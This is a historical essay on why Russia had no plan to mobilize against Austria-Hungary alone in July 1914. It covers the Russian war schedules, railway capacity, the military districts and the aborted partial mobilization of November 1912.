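# Russia's missing partial mobilization plan in July 1914 and the effects of keeping only one war plan ready

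## Mobilization and the crisis of July 1914

In the last week of July 1914 the Russian government wanted to mobilize part of its army against Austria-Hungary without threatening Germany. The General Staff, the officers who prepared the army for war, had plans for fighting both powers together but no worked-out plan for fighting Austria-Hungary alone. Tsar Nicholas II approved a general mobilization, replaced it the same evening with a partial one, and went back to the general one the next day. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, and by 4 August France and Britain were also at war. Historians still argue over how much the missing plan contributed to this escalation. Part of the argument is about how an army of that period got ready to fight and how long that took.

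### How a conscript army got ready

Mobilization meant bringing an army from peace strength to war strength by calling up men, horses and supplies. Concentration meant moving the mobilized units, mostly by rail, to the areas from which they would fight. People in 1914 often called the whole process mobilization. The distinction is useful because a call-up can go smoothly even if the trains then take the troops to the wrong place.

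The great powers of the Continent kept only a fraction of their soldiers in uniform in peacetime. Russia had introduced universal service in 1874. Under the terms that applied from 1912, described in Snopko (2026), *Ćwiczenia rezerwistów armii rosyjskiej w Warszawskim Okręgu Wojskowym przed I wojną światową*, an infantryman or gunner served three years, spent the next 15 in the reserve, and then belonged to the militia until he was 43. Reservists lived largely as civilians, and the army could recall them for exercises only twice, for six weeks at most each time. Mobilization meant returning these men to their regiments. Planners calculated in 1910 that the army might be more than 200,000 reservists short and have to make up the number from the militia. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, Russia had 1,423,000 men under arms before general mobilization and more than 6.5 million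 by the end of 1914, though the second figure includes new conscripts.

*Київський військовий округ у мобілізаційних планах Російської імперії напередодні Першої світової війни*, by the archivist Rena Kovalenko (Коваленко, 2019, in Ukrainian), describes the timetable that officials in Kiev county drew up in June 1914 for bringing reservists from the villages to the city. In Demievka, about five kilometres from the assembly point in Kiev, the police expected to receive the mobilization news at 3 a.m. on the first day. Reservists then had 24 hours to settle their affairs and two hours to walk in, and the army expected 535 of them at 6 a.m. on the second day. The 287 men from Cherniakhiv, some 66 kilometres away, needed 96 carts. They were to change carts on the way, sleep on the road and arrive at 9 a.m. on the third day. If they could not cross the river Stuhna, a longer route would add three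 hours. Borodianka had a railway station, so its 720 men could leave at 7.20 a.m. on the second day and reach Kiev before noon.

The whole county was to supply 10,802 reservists and 3,015 militiamen, and the governor had ordered every county in the province to prepare for the call-up in the same way. Such tables quickly became outdated. In 1913, inspectors found that Kaniv county was still using horse counts from the 1906 census, although a newer census existed. The Kiev papers also contain a calculation for a "partial mobilization" of 1,296 men, which seems to have been a smaller call-up from the same villages over the same roads. The partial mobilization that ministers discussed in July 1914 was different because it meant mobilizing four whole regions of the empire and leaving the rest at peace.

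A reservist went from the assembly point to his regiment, which then joined an army corps, usually made up of two infantry divisions with artillery and cavalry. Planners used the corps as their unit of counting. Each corps needed many trains, and because two trains cannot occupy the same stretch of track, staff officers had to settle the order of movement well in advance.

A delay of a few days mattered because each power measured its mobilization against its rivals'. Sergeev (2014), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)*, gives the Russian General Staff's estimates. In 1911 it put the Russian mobilization period at 16 to 18 days, and by 1913 at 13 to 15, with 40 days for the contingents from the Caucasus and Central Asia. Germany could be ready against Russia in 12 days and Austria-Hungary in 16. A Russian army that started on the same day as the German one would therefore finish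 one to three days later, and any delay for diplomacy would widen the gap unless Germany also waited. Germany also had reason to hurry, because its generals planned to send most of their army against France before turning east, and a Russian head start would reduce the time they had to defeat France. A government could therefore mobilize as a precaution and still frighten its neighbour into doing the same.

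### The military districts and the frontiers

A military district was a regional command. In peacetime its staff ran the garrisons and supplies and prepared for the call-up, and in war the district provided the staffs of field armies. The Kiev district, with 23.2 million inhabitants, provided the staffs of the 3rd and 8th Armies. Seven districts matter for the events of July 1914.

| District | Where it lay | Frontier with Germany or Austria-Hungary | In the partial mobilization? |
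| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| St. Petersburg | The capital and the eastern Baltic | None | No |
| Vilna | Lithuania and the provinces around it | German East Prussia | No |
| Warsaw | Most of Russian Poland | Germany to the north and west, Austrian Galicia to the south | No |
| Kiev | Central and western Ukraine | Austrian Galicia and Bukovina | Yes |
| Odessa | The Black Sea coast, as far as Romania | None | Yes |
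| Moscow | Central Russia | None | Yes |
| Kazan | The Volga and the Urals | None | Yes |

The foreign minister, Sazonov (1914), in *The July Crisis*, correctly named the four districts in a statement of 2 August 1914. Some later accounts get them wrong. Коваленко, for example, lists Warsaw instead of Kazan.

The slip is easy to make because, on a map, the Warsaw district looks like the obvious place from which to threaten Austria-Hungary. It covered most of the Polish salient, the Russian territory that extended west between East Prussia and Galicia. As Snopko describes it, an army there could strike toward Berlin or Vienna but could itself be attacked from the north and the south. Five corps were garrisoned in the district in peacetime. But it bordered Germany as well as Austria-Hungary, so Russia could not bring these troops to war strength against one neighbour without the other seeing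 a mobilized army on its border. A mobilization meant to avoid threatening Germany therefore had to leave out Warsaw, and with it a long stretch of the frontier with Galicia. The Moscow and Kazan districts bordered no likely European enemy, and their troops, including units that Sukhomlinov, the war minister, had moved there from Poland in 1910, had a long way to travel.

### Alliances, murder and ultimatum

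Germany and Austria-Hungary had been allies since 1879, and Italy joined them in 1882 to form the Triple Alliance. France and Russia responded with a military convention, concluded in 1892 and ratified in 1893. According to Sergeev, France would help Russia if Germany attacked it, or if Austria-Hungary did so with German backing, and Russia accepted a matching obligation to France. If the Triple Alliance began to mobilize, both partners would also start concentrating their forces, France with 1.3 million men and Russia with at least 700,000 to 800,000. No treaty obliged Russia to defend Serbia. Britain had settled its colonial disputes with France and Russia but had promised neither an army.

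On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. The city was the capital of Bosnia, which Austria-Hungary had annexed in 1908. Princip had obtained weapons and some training through renegade officers of Serbian intelligence. Leaders in Vienna wanted to use the murder to break Serbia's power. On 5 July Germany assured them of its support and urged them to act quickly.

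The Russian Government's *The Russian Orange Book* (1914), a collection of diplomatic papers, opens with a telegram from Belgrade reporting that the Austrian minister had presented an ultimatum there at six in the evening of 23 July. The finance minister received it because the Serbian prime minister was away campaigning. Serbia had 48 hours to accept every demand. By Sazonov's account, the Austrian ambassador gave the Russian government the text 17 hours after the ultimatum was presented in Belgrade, which left it about 31 hours before the deadline.

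In a statement issued the day after Germany declared war, Sazonov objected that Serbia could not carry out some of the demands and that others were incompatible with the dignity of an independent state. He saw the demands as an Austrian bid for hegemony in the Balkans. The statement was meant to defend Russia's conduct, but the interest it described was real. Russia had given way over Bosnia in 1909, and its ministers feared that a second retreat would damage its standing among the Balkan states.

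Russia was less prepared for a war with Germany. The German army could mobilize faster, and Russian rearmament had barely begun. The army's Great Programme received final approval only on 7 July 1914 and had four years to run. Mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone therefore appealed to the diplomats, who thought it would show Vienna that Russia was serious about Serbia without giving Berlin a good reason to mobilize too.

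The American historian Sean McMeekin, quoted in Konstantin Tarasov's *Мобилизация как провокация?* (Тарасов, 2023), reads the partial mobilization less charitably, as a diplomatic trick to show France, and above all Britain, that Russia had given Germany no pretext for war. This reading is not strictly incompatible with deterrence, since a minister could hope to deter Vienna and also want to look blameless in London if deterrence failed.

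### The people who decided

Nicholas II made the final decisions, and the army could not mobilize without his signature. Sergei Sazonov had been foreign minister since 1910. Vladimir Sukhomlinov, war minister since 1909, had carried out the army's most recent reforms. General Nikolai Yanushkevich, the Chief of the General Staff, had held his post for only a few months. General Iurii Danilov, the Quartermaster-General, was in charge of war planning and had argued for a heavy blow against East Prussia. General Sergei Dobrorolskii headed the mobilization section, which maintained the schedules, and was Yanushkevich's main adviser on them.

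Dobrorolskii is also one of the main witnesses. He wrote his recollections in exile and published them in Belgrade in 1921, and German and French translations followed within two years. He later complained that all sides had used them in the dispute over war guilt. Тарасов advises some caution. Dobrorolskii presented himself as the one officer who had understood from the start that Russia could not avoid war with Germany, and memoirists often claim such foresight in hindsight. His most quoted remark is also misleading in English translation, where he appears to state that war was a "settled matter" after the decisions of 24 and 25 July, as if the government had chosen it. The Russian phrase is impersonal and fatalistic, closer to "war was already foreordained", and leaves open who had ordained it.

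Dobrorolskii is more reliable on what his own office had and had not prepared. He wrote that the General Staff had made no provision in its preparatory work for a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary. Frantz, an official of the German state archive, saw no reason to doubt him on this in *Die russische Mobilmachung 1914*, although Frantz wanted to blame Russia for the war and rejected much of Dobrorolskii's reasoning. Dobrorolskii was also admitting to a gap in the work of the section he ran, which gives his account some weight.

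### What the government decided, 24 to 30 July

On 24 July the Council of Ministers agreed to seek the Tsar's authority to mobilize the Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan districts if events required it, and on 25 July he approved this in principle. He also put into force the Period Preparatory to War, a set of readiness measures short of mobilization that had been regulated in 1913. Some historians treat these measures as a mobilization in disguise. Тарасов cites Anthony Heywood and Bruce Menning against this view. They found that on 24 and 25 July nobody ordered units toward the frontier and no units moved there by rail. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. On 29 July the Tsar approved general mobilization and then cancelled it in favour of partial mobilization, and on 30 July he ordered general mobilization for good. The army carried it out under Schedule 19, a plan whose drafters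 had assumed war with both Germany and Austria-Hungary.

Russia still used the Julian calendar, which ran 13 days behind the Gregorian calendar of western Europe. The Russian telegram about the ultimatum is dated in both calendars, July 10 (23), and an order from the Kiev district puts the first day of mobilization on 18 July, which was 31 July in Berlin. Dates here are Gregorian (New Style), and the table also gives the Julian dates.

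| New Style | Russian calendar | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 June | 15 June | Princip kills Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo |
| 5 July | 22 June | Germany promises to support Austria-Hungary |
| 23 July | 10 July | Austria-Hungary presents its ultimatum to Serbia |
| 24 July | 11 July | Russian ministers agree to propose a partial mobilization |
| 25 July | 12 July | The Tsar approves it in principle; Austria-Hungary rejects Serbia's reply |
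| 26 July | 13 July | The Period Preparatory to War begins |
| 28 July | 15 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | 16 July | The Tsar approves general mobilization, then orders a partial one instead |
| 30 July | 17 July | The Tsar orders general mobilization; the telegrams go out shortly after 6 p.m. |
| 31 July | 18 July | First day of Russian general mobilization; Germany demands that Russia stop by noon the next day |
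| 1 August | 19 July | Germany declares war on Russia |

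## Why every Russian schedule assumed war with both Germany and Austria-Hungary

The Russian army mobilized on 31 July 1914 under Schedule 19, one of a long numbered series. A mobilization schedule was the General Staff's set of tables for a war, listing the units that would take the field, where they would get their men and horses, and which trains would carry them.

Russian officers began planning for war against both Germany and Austria-Hungary after the two signed their alliance in 1879. Nikolai Obruchev, who then headed the General Staff, revised the plans in 1883, 1887 and 1890. The 1890 version, which Sergeev identifies as the fourteenth schedule, already had two options, one for a German main attack on Russia and the other for a German main attack on France. Germany was Russia's enemy in both. Later planners kept asking where Germany would send most of its army, but they assumed that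 it would fight Russia.

The General Staff did plan for war with a single enemy in the Caucasus. One of its three cases there had Russia fighting the Ottoman Empire alone, although the planners thought this the least likely. They had no case for fighting Austria-Hungary alone. A war with only the Ottoman Empire would have occupied a few corps on a remote frontier, but a war with Austria-Hungary would have tied up much of the army near the German border.

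### The defensive schedule of 1910

Russia lost a war to Japan in 1905, and during the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09 the war minister, General Roediger, declared that the army could not fight at all. Schedule 18, which the General Staff completed in 1910 under his successor Sukhomlinov, was designed for an army in this weakened state. Luntinen (1984), in *French Information on the Russian War Plans 1880-1914*, describes the plan using reports by French military attachés and the work of Zaionchkovskii, a Soviet historian who had used Russian archives. The planners expected the Germans to attack in great force before Russia was ready, so the army would assemble well east of the Polish salient and leave the frontier provinces almost empty. This idea came from a 1903 plan, made when Russia expected to have much of its army in the Far East. The planners also allowed for an attack by Turkey or even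 Japan.

In the 1910 plan, four armies faced East Prussia, one faced the Austrians in Galicia, and two guarded St. Petersburg and the Romanian border (Walsh 2016, *The Russian Army and the Conduct of Operations in 1914*). Walsh calls this plan the 1910 version of Plan 19, while Sergeev calls it Schedule 18. So four years before ministers wanted to mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone, the army's plan treated it as the lesser enemy.

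The French knew only parts of the Russian plan and disliked what they knew. Their staff calculated that Russian troops ready to act on the nineteenth day would not reach the frontier of southern Posen, in eastern Germany, until after the thirtieth. By then the French expected to have won or lost their own battle in Lorraine. In September 1910 General Gerngross, the Russian Chief of the General Staff, assured them that his army would cross the German frontier on the twentieth day. Luntinen compares this assurance with the actual plan and concludes that Gerngross lied.

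### Alekseev, Danilov and the compromise of 1912

At conferences in 1911 and 1912, senior generals from Russia's military districts also objected strongly to giving up whole provinces without a battle. Luntinen credits them, more than the French, with the change of plan that followed.

The critics disagreed about where to attack. General Mikhail Alekseev, of the Kiev district, wanted to strike Austria-Hungary, take Budapest and go on to Vienna. Danilov wanted to strike East Prussia, occupy Königsberg and so straighten the northern side of the Polish salient. He believed Russia would have about 60 days to do this while most of the German army was marching on Paris. Sergeev counts Danilov among the critics of Schedule 18, whereas Luntinen, following Zaionchkovskii, names him as Sukhomlinov's chief planner at the time. These accounts are closer than they appear, because Schedule 18 had already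 put most of the army opposite Germany, and an offensive into East Prussia kept that priority but replaced defence with attack.

Alekseev and Danilov disagreed about which enemy to prioritize in a war against both Germany and Austria-Hungary. If Alekseev had won outright, the General Staff's plan would have concentrated on Austria-Hungary but still assumed that Germany was in the war. The generals instead combined the two proposals at a meeting on 5 March 1912. Under the new Schedule 19, Russia would attack both powers before general mobilization was complete.

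The schedule had two variants, A for Austria and G for Germany. The table follows Walsh for 1910 and Sergeev for 1912. Walsh omits the 8th Army from both variants but otherwise gives the same distribution.

| Schedule | Facing Germany | Facing Austria-Hungary | Elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 (1910) | 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th Armies | 3rd Army | 6th (St. Petersburg), 7th (Romanian border) |
| 19, variant A (1912) | 1st, 2nd Armies | 3rd, 4th, 5th, 8th Armies | 6th (Baltic), 7th (Black Sea coast) |
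| 19, variant G (1912) | 1st, 2nd, 4th Armies | 3rd, 5th, 8th Armies | 6th (Baltic), 7th (Black Sea coast) |

Variant A was for a war in which Germany sent its main force against France and left only a few corps in the east. Most staff officers thought this the more likely case. Russia would seek a decisive victory over Austria-Hungary, but two armies, which Sergeev describes as the best in men and weapons, would still invade East Prussia. The four armies facing Austria-Hungary would assemble along a line that began at Ivangorod and Lublin, in the Polish salient, so even the Austrian half of variant A relied on the Warsaw district.

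The French attachés counted in corps, and their figures make the overlap between the variants easier to see.

| Main German effort | Corps facing Germany | Battalions | Corps facing Austria-Hungary | Battalions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Against Russia | 17 | 816 | 9 | 504 |
| Against France | 13 | 688 | 13 | 632 |

Only four of the 26 corps move from one front to the other between the two cases, which at 32 battalions per corps accounts for the whole difference of 128 battalions. On these figures, Germany would have faced slightly more Russian battalions than Austria-Hungary would, even in the case that favoured a campaign against Austria-Hungary. The figure for Germany is probably too high, because the Russian staff had reason to exaggerate to French officers what it would send against Germany, and had done so in 1910. Thirteen corps would normally contain 26 infantry divisions,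 but Russia fought the border battles in East Prussia in August 1914 with seventeen and a half. Even that smaller force was large, and no one could have mobilized it without alarming Germany.

The order of the attacks is also evidence that variant A was not a plan for war with Austria-Hungary alone. According to Luntinen, the Russians intended to attack East Prussia after the fifteenth day, with the eight or nine corps then available, and Austria-Hungary on the twentieth day. They would have been fighting Germany for several days before their main offensive in the south began.

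The schedule allowed some flexibility. Four corps were to wait around Brest, a rail junction between the two fronts, until the General Staff knew how strong the Germans in the east were. The history blog Roads to the Great War (2019) puts the deadline for choosing between the variants at day nine. General Palitsyn, an earlier chief of staff, had similarly told the French in 1908 that he hoped for definite news of German movements by the tenth day. That news would have to come from France. The allies had once tried carrier pigeons, but only 8 out of 65 arrived. By 1912–13 they had daily wireless contact. The General Staff had thought hard about how to delay deciding where to send the four corps, but it assumed a war with both powers in either case.

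### The French alliance, the salient and the expected enemy

Obruchev had wanted to deal with Austria-Hungary first. In the talks that led to the military convention of 1892, he told the French that Russia would send its main forces against Austria-Hungary whatever Germany did. He argued that the empire's Slav subjects would not fight Russia and that the empire would collapse. The French asked him to leave eleven corps facing Austria-Hungary and send another eleven against Germany. Over the next two decades, Russian planning moved some way toward the French view. Luntinen attributes this mainly to Germany's growing strength and only partly to French insistence.

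In 1910 and 1911 France and Russia changed the terms of their alliance. They confirmed that both would mobilize at once if Germany did, but agreed to consult first if only Austria-Hungary or Italy mobilized. Russia could no longer count on French help in a war with Austria-Hungary alone, so planning for that war would have meant planning to fight without a committed ally.

The promises about Germany became more exact at the same time. In July 1912 General Zhilinskii, by then Chief of the General Staff, told his French counterpart, Joseph Joffre, that Russia would attack Germany with at least 800,000 men and that the Germans would feel the offensive after the fifteenth day. He made this a definite commitment in August 1913, and the Tsar assured Joffre that he could count on the Russian army. Luntinen defends the promise against later critics who called it rash, because the schedule did place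 eight or nine corps on the Prussian frontier by the fifteenth day. But his own figures for a typical corps come to about 29,000 rifles and sabres, so nine corps would have supplied only about 260,000 fighting men. The rest of the 800,000 would have had to come from troops farther back or still on their trains. With so little margin for meeting the commitment, the planners had no reason to design a mobilization that kept the Vilna and Warsaw districts at peace.

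French loans strengthened the commitment. In 1913 the two governments negotiated loans of about 500 million francs a year for Russian railways, on condition that Russia built certain strategic lines within four years. Many of the improvements the French wanted were on routes to Warsaw and Brest, from which Russia could threaten Germany sooner. The Russian General Staff had come to share this preference. Luntinen does not think French generals dictated Russian strategy, and the Russians kept large forces opposite Austria-Hungary, Turkey and Sweden despite Joffre's objections.

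Even without any alliance, geography would have pushed the planners toward a two-front plan. Germany could attack the Polish salient from East Prussia toward Belostok while Austria-Hungary attacked from Przemysl toward Brest. If both succeeded, the Russian troops in Poland would be cut off from the rest of the empire. French officers thought such an attack improbable but saw that the fear of it dominated Russian planning. In 1913 the French asked about a surprise attack by the troops already in the Warsaw district and learned that only three of its ten infantry divisions could move at once, because the others had to hold fortresses and guard the Austrian border. Sending those troops south would have left the northern side open and relied on Germany to stay out.

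Few Russian officers would have trusted Germany to stay out of a war with Austria-Hungary. In 1909 it had backed Austria-Hungary over Bosnia with a message that Russians could read as an ultimatum. According to Тарасов, Dobrorolskii later wrote that the close ties between the two empires made war with both the most likely case. Luntinen suggests that the French, by contrast, wanted the consultation clause partly because they thought Germany might leave Austria-Hungary to fight alone. But the Russian officers had good grounds for their belief, and Germany's promise to support Austria-Hungary on 5 July 1914 proved them right.

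Caution also favored preparing for war with both. If Russia prepared for both enemies and Germany stayed neutral, some armies would stand idle on the German frontier. If Russia prepared for Austria-Hungary alone and Germany attacked, Russia might lose Poland and its main armies with it. Walsh makes a similar point about variant A, since a German offensive in the east would have caught Russia with its forces concentrated against Austria-Hungary, and planners had to provide for this although they thought it unlikely. The argument is hard to fault on military grounds, but it omits Germany's likely reaction, which was left to the diplomats, who had no part in drafting the schedules.

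### How the railways limited the plan

An army corps needed between 128 and 142 trains, and Luntinen uses 130 as a round figure. A double-track line with signals that kept trains a safe distance apart could carry 48 trains a day. The railways kept a quarter of their capacity for civilians, which left 36 trains a day for the army. The French used figures of 32 military trains a day for the main double lines to the frontier and 14 for the single line through Riga to Kovno. The railways needed five or six days to change over from civilian to military traffic.

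A corps therefore occupied a double line for about four days (130 ÷ 32) and a single line for more than nine (130 ÷ 14). French officers counted only eight lines from the interior to the western frontier, so several corps had to use the same line in turn.

| Corps sharing the line | Trains | Days on a double line (32 a day) | Days on a single line (14 a day) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 130 | 4.1 | 9.3 |
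| 2 | 260 | 8.1 | 18.6 |
| 3 | 390 | 12.2 | 27.9 |
| 4 | 520 | 16.3 | 37.1 |

Suppose three corps from central Russia had to travel the double-track line from Moscow to Brest. Infantry in the interior districts was ready on about the tenth day. If the first corps began loading that morning, its last train would leave early on day 14. The second corps would finish on day 18 and the third on day 22. The journey took three to five days, so the last troops would reach Brest between day 25 and day 27. The real tables were more complicated because units did not all become ready at once, but the result agrees with the French estimate of three to four weeks for the whole concentration.

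The order in which the corps travelled was a military decision. Moving the third corps to the front of the queue would bring it to the frontier eight days sooner and delay each of the other two by four. If the staff changed a destination, it had to find unloading platforms, food and ammunition at the new place, and check that the trains did not block those of another corps where two routes met. Given months, officers could work all this out, as they did for the four corps at Brest, but after the first trains had left they would have had to do it while the old timetable was still running.

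The railway lines were also better suited to a war with both powers. Four of the eight ended at Kovno or Warsaw, and a fifth close to Brest. The other three ran to Kovel and Proskurov, nearer the Austrian frontier, and one of those had only a single track. Troops from Moscow and the Volga bound for Galicia would therefore often pass through the Warsaw district or get off there, which was one reason calling up only four districts would cause so much trouble. An Austria-only plan was physically possible, but it would have needed its own timetable for all eight lines, and the General Staff saw little reason to write one because it did not believe Russia would fight Austria-Hungary alone.

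### The Period Preparatory to War

An interdepartmental commission under General Aleksandr Lukomskii, then head of the mobilization section, had drafted the regulation for the Period Preparatory to War by May 1912, and the Tsar approved it early in 1913. Sergeev dates the approval to 15 March in the New Style. Copies of the regulation that the German army captured during the war point to 2 March, and someone may have converted the date between calendars twice.

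Under the procedure that Sergeev describes, the ministers of war, the navy and foreign affairs first had to agree that war was inevitable. A special cabinet meeting then considered their view, and the Tsar made the final decision. This was a strict requirement for measures that the regulation's preamble linked to a period of diplomatic tension, which might end without a war.

The Berlin pamphlet *Rußlands Mobilmachung für den Weltkrieg* (1919) summarizes the captured extracts. Its purpose was to show that Russia had secretly prepared for war, so its comments need caution, but it gives the measures in detail. They came in two stages, each needing its own decision by the Council of Ministers and the Tsar. The first stage used money already in the budget, while the second required extra funds.

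| | First stage | Second stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men | Troops return to their garrisons; soldiers lose their leave; reservists and militia come in for exercises, within the year's quota | More reservists and militia come in, beyond the year's quota |
| Frontier | Troops take up frontier protection under cover of manoeuvres | Fortresses begin to arm; soldiers' families leave the frontier zone |
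| Railways | Units receive their transport tables; officers take charge of stations; guards protect lines near the frontier | Guards protect lines in the interior; rolling stock moves back from the frontier; demolition parties get ready |
| Supplies and secrecy | Units draw food and ammunition; military censorship begins; gold and securities move inland | Crews lay mines at sea; food stocks go to the concentration areas |

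Even the first stage could bring in many men. According to the pamphlet, 490,000 reservists and 400,000 militiamen were due for exercises in 1914, although some had already served that spring. Under the regulation, commanders were to distribute such men among the frontier corps in line with the mobilization tables. A corps that had done all this would mobilize faster and more smoothly, but it would still lack most of its reservists and horses, and its trains would not have left for the front. An observer across the border who could see guards on the bridges and reservists at the barracks would have had trouble telling these preparations from mobilization.

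Like the schedules, the regulation was poorly suited to a quarrel with only one neighbour. Its cost estimates for a period of tension covered four regions: 50 million roubles for the western border, more than 20 million for the Far East, almost 12 million for the Caucasus and about 13 million for Turkestan. The western border region included both Germany and Austria-Hungary. Two of the captured extracts came from the staff of the Warsaw district and from that district's XV Corps, which planners had assigned to the German front. When the government brought the measures into force on 26 July 1914, four days before the general mobilization, it was therefore preparing in places where Germany would notice.

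### Schedule 20 and the planned reform of the districts

The General Staff did not regard Schedule 19 as final. The government ratified Schedule 20 in 1913, but the army was still using Schedule 19 in the summer of 1914. Luntinen mentions a new concentration plan due that autumn, presumably Schedule 20. According to Sergeev, Schedule 20 largely repeated the earlier deployment. The government had considered partial mobilization in November 1912, so the planners had recent warning that ministers might ask for it, but they still left it out.

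Another reform might have done more. Frantz, drawing on Dobrorolskii's recollections, reports that the Russians intended each military district to be able to mobilize on its own by the end of 1914. In July 1914 the districts still depended on one another, above all for reservists. A self-contained district would have had enough men, horses and stores to bring its own units to war strength. The government could then have mobilized Kiev and Odessa first and Warsaw later, without finding that Warsaw's reservists had gone elsewhere.

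In 1910 Sukhomlinov took a step toward local mobilization by stationing many corps in the regions where their reservists lived. This method was of limited use in Poland because the army did not want regiments there to fill up with Poles, whose loyalty its officers doubted. French observers expected mobilization to bring as many as 80 Polish reservists into a company. To mobilize entirely from local men, the Warsaw district would have had to accept even more Poles or keep more Russian soldiers under arms in peacetime. The Great Programme would have supplied extra soldiers, but not in full until 1917.

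The evidence for the deadline is also thin, since it comes from one man, who headed the responsible section and had an interest in showing that his office was about to solve the problem. Military reforms often run late, as Russia's had before. Still, the claim is plausible. If it is right, the worst of the difficulty in July 1914 was temporary, and six months later a partial call-up might have left the remaining districts able to mobilize in good order.

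Bringing the Moscow and Kazan corps to war strength without disturbing their neighbours would have solved the problem of mobilization but not of concentration, because the only timetables for moving those corps assumed war with both powers. Planners would still have had to decide where an army facing Austria-Hungary alone should assemble, how it would protect its northern flank if the Warsaw district stayed at peace, and which trains would carry it. Nothing in the accounts of Schedule 20 suggests that anyone had begun this work.

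## The proposals for partial mobilization in November 1912 and July 1914

Nicholas II came close to ordering a partial mobilization in November 1912, during the First Balkan War. Of the men who handled the question in July 1914, Sazonov and Sukhomlinov had taken part in the 1912 debate, and Dobrorolskii had already been working in the mobilization section at the time.

### The Balkan War and the Tsar's proposal

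In October 1912 Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro went to war with the Ottoman Empire and quickly drove its army back almost to Constantinople. Serbia hoped to gain a port on the Adriatic. Austria-Hungary wanted an independent Albania along the coast, which would keep Serbia from the sea. Russia supported Serbia, although Sazonov later recalled that the port itself had only local importance.

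Gusev (2019), in *Да ли су Руси желели рат?* ("Did the Russians Want War?"), uses police reports, diaries and ministry papers to trace the mood in Russia that autumn. He concludes that Russian society leaned toward war, but more from national pride than from a wish to protect Serbia. Many people thought war was close. The poet Alexander Blok heard at his mother's tea table that the Austrians had mobilized eight corps on the frontier, and a villager in Vologda province wrote in his diary that Austria had 800,000 men ready to fight. Nationalist newspapers accused the government of near-treason for its caution. Sazonov complained to the Serbian envoy that Serbia seemed to keep two representatives in Russia, one for the government and one for the journalists.

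Sukhomlinov acted before the ministers had agreed on anything. On 28 October he asked Vladimir Kokovtsov, the prime minister and finance minister, for 63 million roubles to strengthen the defences facing Austria-Hungary, adding that the Tsar had already approved the request. Three days later Kokovtsov told the Council of Ministers that the powers were still looking for a peaceful solution and that Russia should not treat war as certain. The Council gave Sukhomlinov the money anyway, although he had plainly put the request together in a hurry.

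According to Kokovtsov's memoirs, as Gusev summarizes them, Tsar Nicholas met the commanders of the Warsaw and Kiev districts in November 1912 and decided to mobilize all of the Kiev district and part of the Warsaw district, and to prepare to mobilize the Odessa district. He expected the German emperor to support him. The telegrams for this partial mobilization were ready on 22 November, but Nicholas held them back to consult his senior ministers first.

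The list of districts differed from the one that the ministers adopted in 1914.

| District | November 1912 | July 1914 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kiev | All of it | All of it |
| Warsaw | Part of it | Left out |
| Odessa | Preparations only | All of it |
| Moscow | Left out | All of it |
| Kazan | Left out | All of it |

The 1912 list therefore included the Warsaw district, at least in part. This made some military sense because the troops in southern Poland faced Galicia directly and had a short way to travel. In 1914 the ministers left Warsaw out to avoid alarming Germany and chose the distant Moscow and Kazan districts instead. Even if someone had kept the 1912 papers, they would have been of little use for mobilizing the four districts chosen in 1914.

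### Kokovtsov's objections

Kokovtsov recalled telling the Tsar that the measure was a mobilization whatever the government called it, and that Russia's opponents would answer it with war. Nicholas had said that he did not intend to mobilize against Germany. Kokovtsov believed him but thought this made little difference, since Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary and would judge the measure by its effect on its ally. The ministers also objected that Russia could not take such a step without consulting France. Kokovtsov proposed instead keeping the oldest class of conscripts in the ranks for up to six more months. The Tsar agreed somewhat reluctantly, and nobody sent the telegrams.

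The journals of the Council of Ministers, which Gusev compares with the memoirs, give a less dramatic version. They record that Sukhomlinov wrote to Kokovtsov on 22 November about the need for military preparations. Kokovtsov informed the Tsar on 24 November, and a meeting with Nicholas followed. Sazonov raised the main objection there, warning that mobilizing would only worsen relations with Austria-Hungary and encourage Serbia to be as unyielding as possible. The Council decided to start buying horses, strengthen the guards on bridges and move cavalry closer to the Austrian frontier. It postponed mobilization and made it dependent on how the situation developed.

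Gusev dates the conference in Kokovtsov's memoirs to 19 November. He does not state which calendar he is using, but the gap is much smaller than the 13 days that a confusion of calendars would produce. The journals, which officials compiled at the time, fit better with telegrams that were ready on 22 November, whereas Kokovtsov was writing years later about an episode in which he came off well. But such minutes tend to smooth over quarrels, particularly between a prime minister and his sovereign, and Kokovtsov may well have argued as he remembered and got the day wrong. Mental Floss' *World War I Centennial* describes a furious Council demanding that the Tsar cancel orders he had given behind its back. Nicholas had consulted his ministers before any order went out, though the Council's anger is believable after the affair of the 63 million roubles.

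The measure that replaced mobilization was to keep the oldest class of soldiers in service after the new recruits arrived, which gave a regiment four classes instead of three. Gusev writes that this brought the troops in the western districts up to war strength, but that is probably true only of the best-manned units. In peacetime, infantry near the western border stood at between three-fifths and three-quarters of war strength. An extra third would have raised it to between four-fifths (0.6 × 4/3) and full strength (0.75 × 4/3). Infantry kept at half strength would have reached only two-thirds.

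The retained soldiers seem to have accepted the extra months of service. A nationalist deputy told the Duma, the Russian parliament, that men in Kiev had cheered the news, and police agents, who were less likely to embellish, reported a good mood among the troops in the capital. Reservists were less predictable. In Smolensk the police picked up rumours among them that they should not answer a call-up. By keeping men who were already in barracks, the government avoided having to find out how many reservists would come.

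### Why no plan followed

In November 1912 the government had wanted to mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone, and it then had 20 months to prepare for the next such occasion. Menning (2017), in *The Mobilization Crises of 1912 and 1914 in Russian Perspective*, describes the links between the two crises as overlooked and neglected. No known document explains why the General Staff did not write an Austria-only plan in that time, but the circumstances suggest several reasons.

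One possible explanation for the missing plan is that the 1912 debate was about diplomacy. Sean McMeekin, quoted by Tarasov, writes that Kokovtsov pointed out in November 1912, as Dobrorolskii did in July 1914, that a partial mobilization without the Warsaw railway junction was technically impossible. This is hard to reconcile with Gusev's account, because the proposal Kokovtsov opposed did include part of the Warsaw district. His recorded objections concern how Austria-Hungary and Germany would react. They would have applied equally to a mobilization with a perfect timetable, so they gave the staff no reason to write a better plan.

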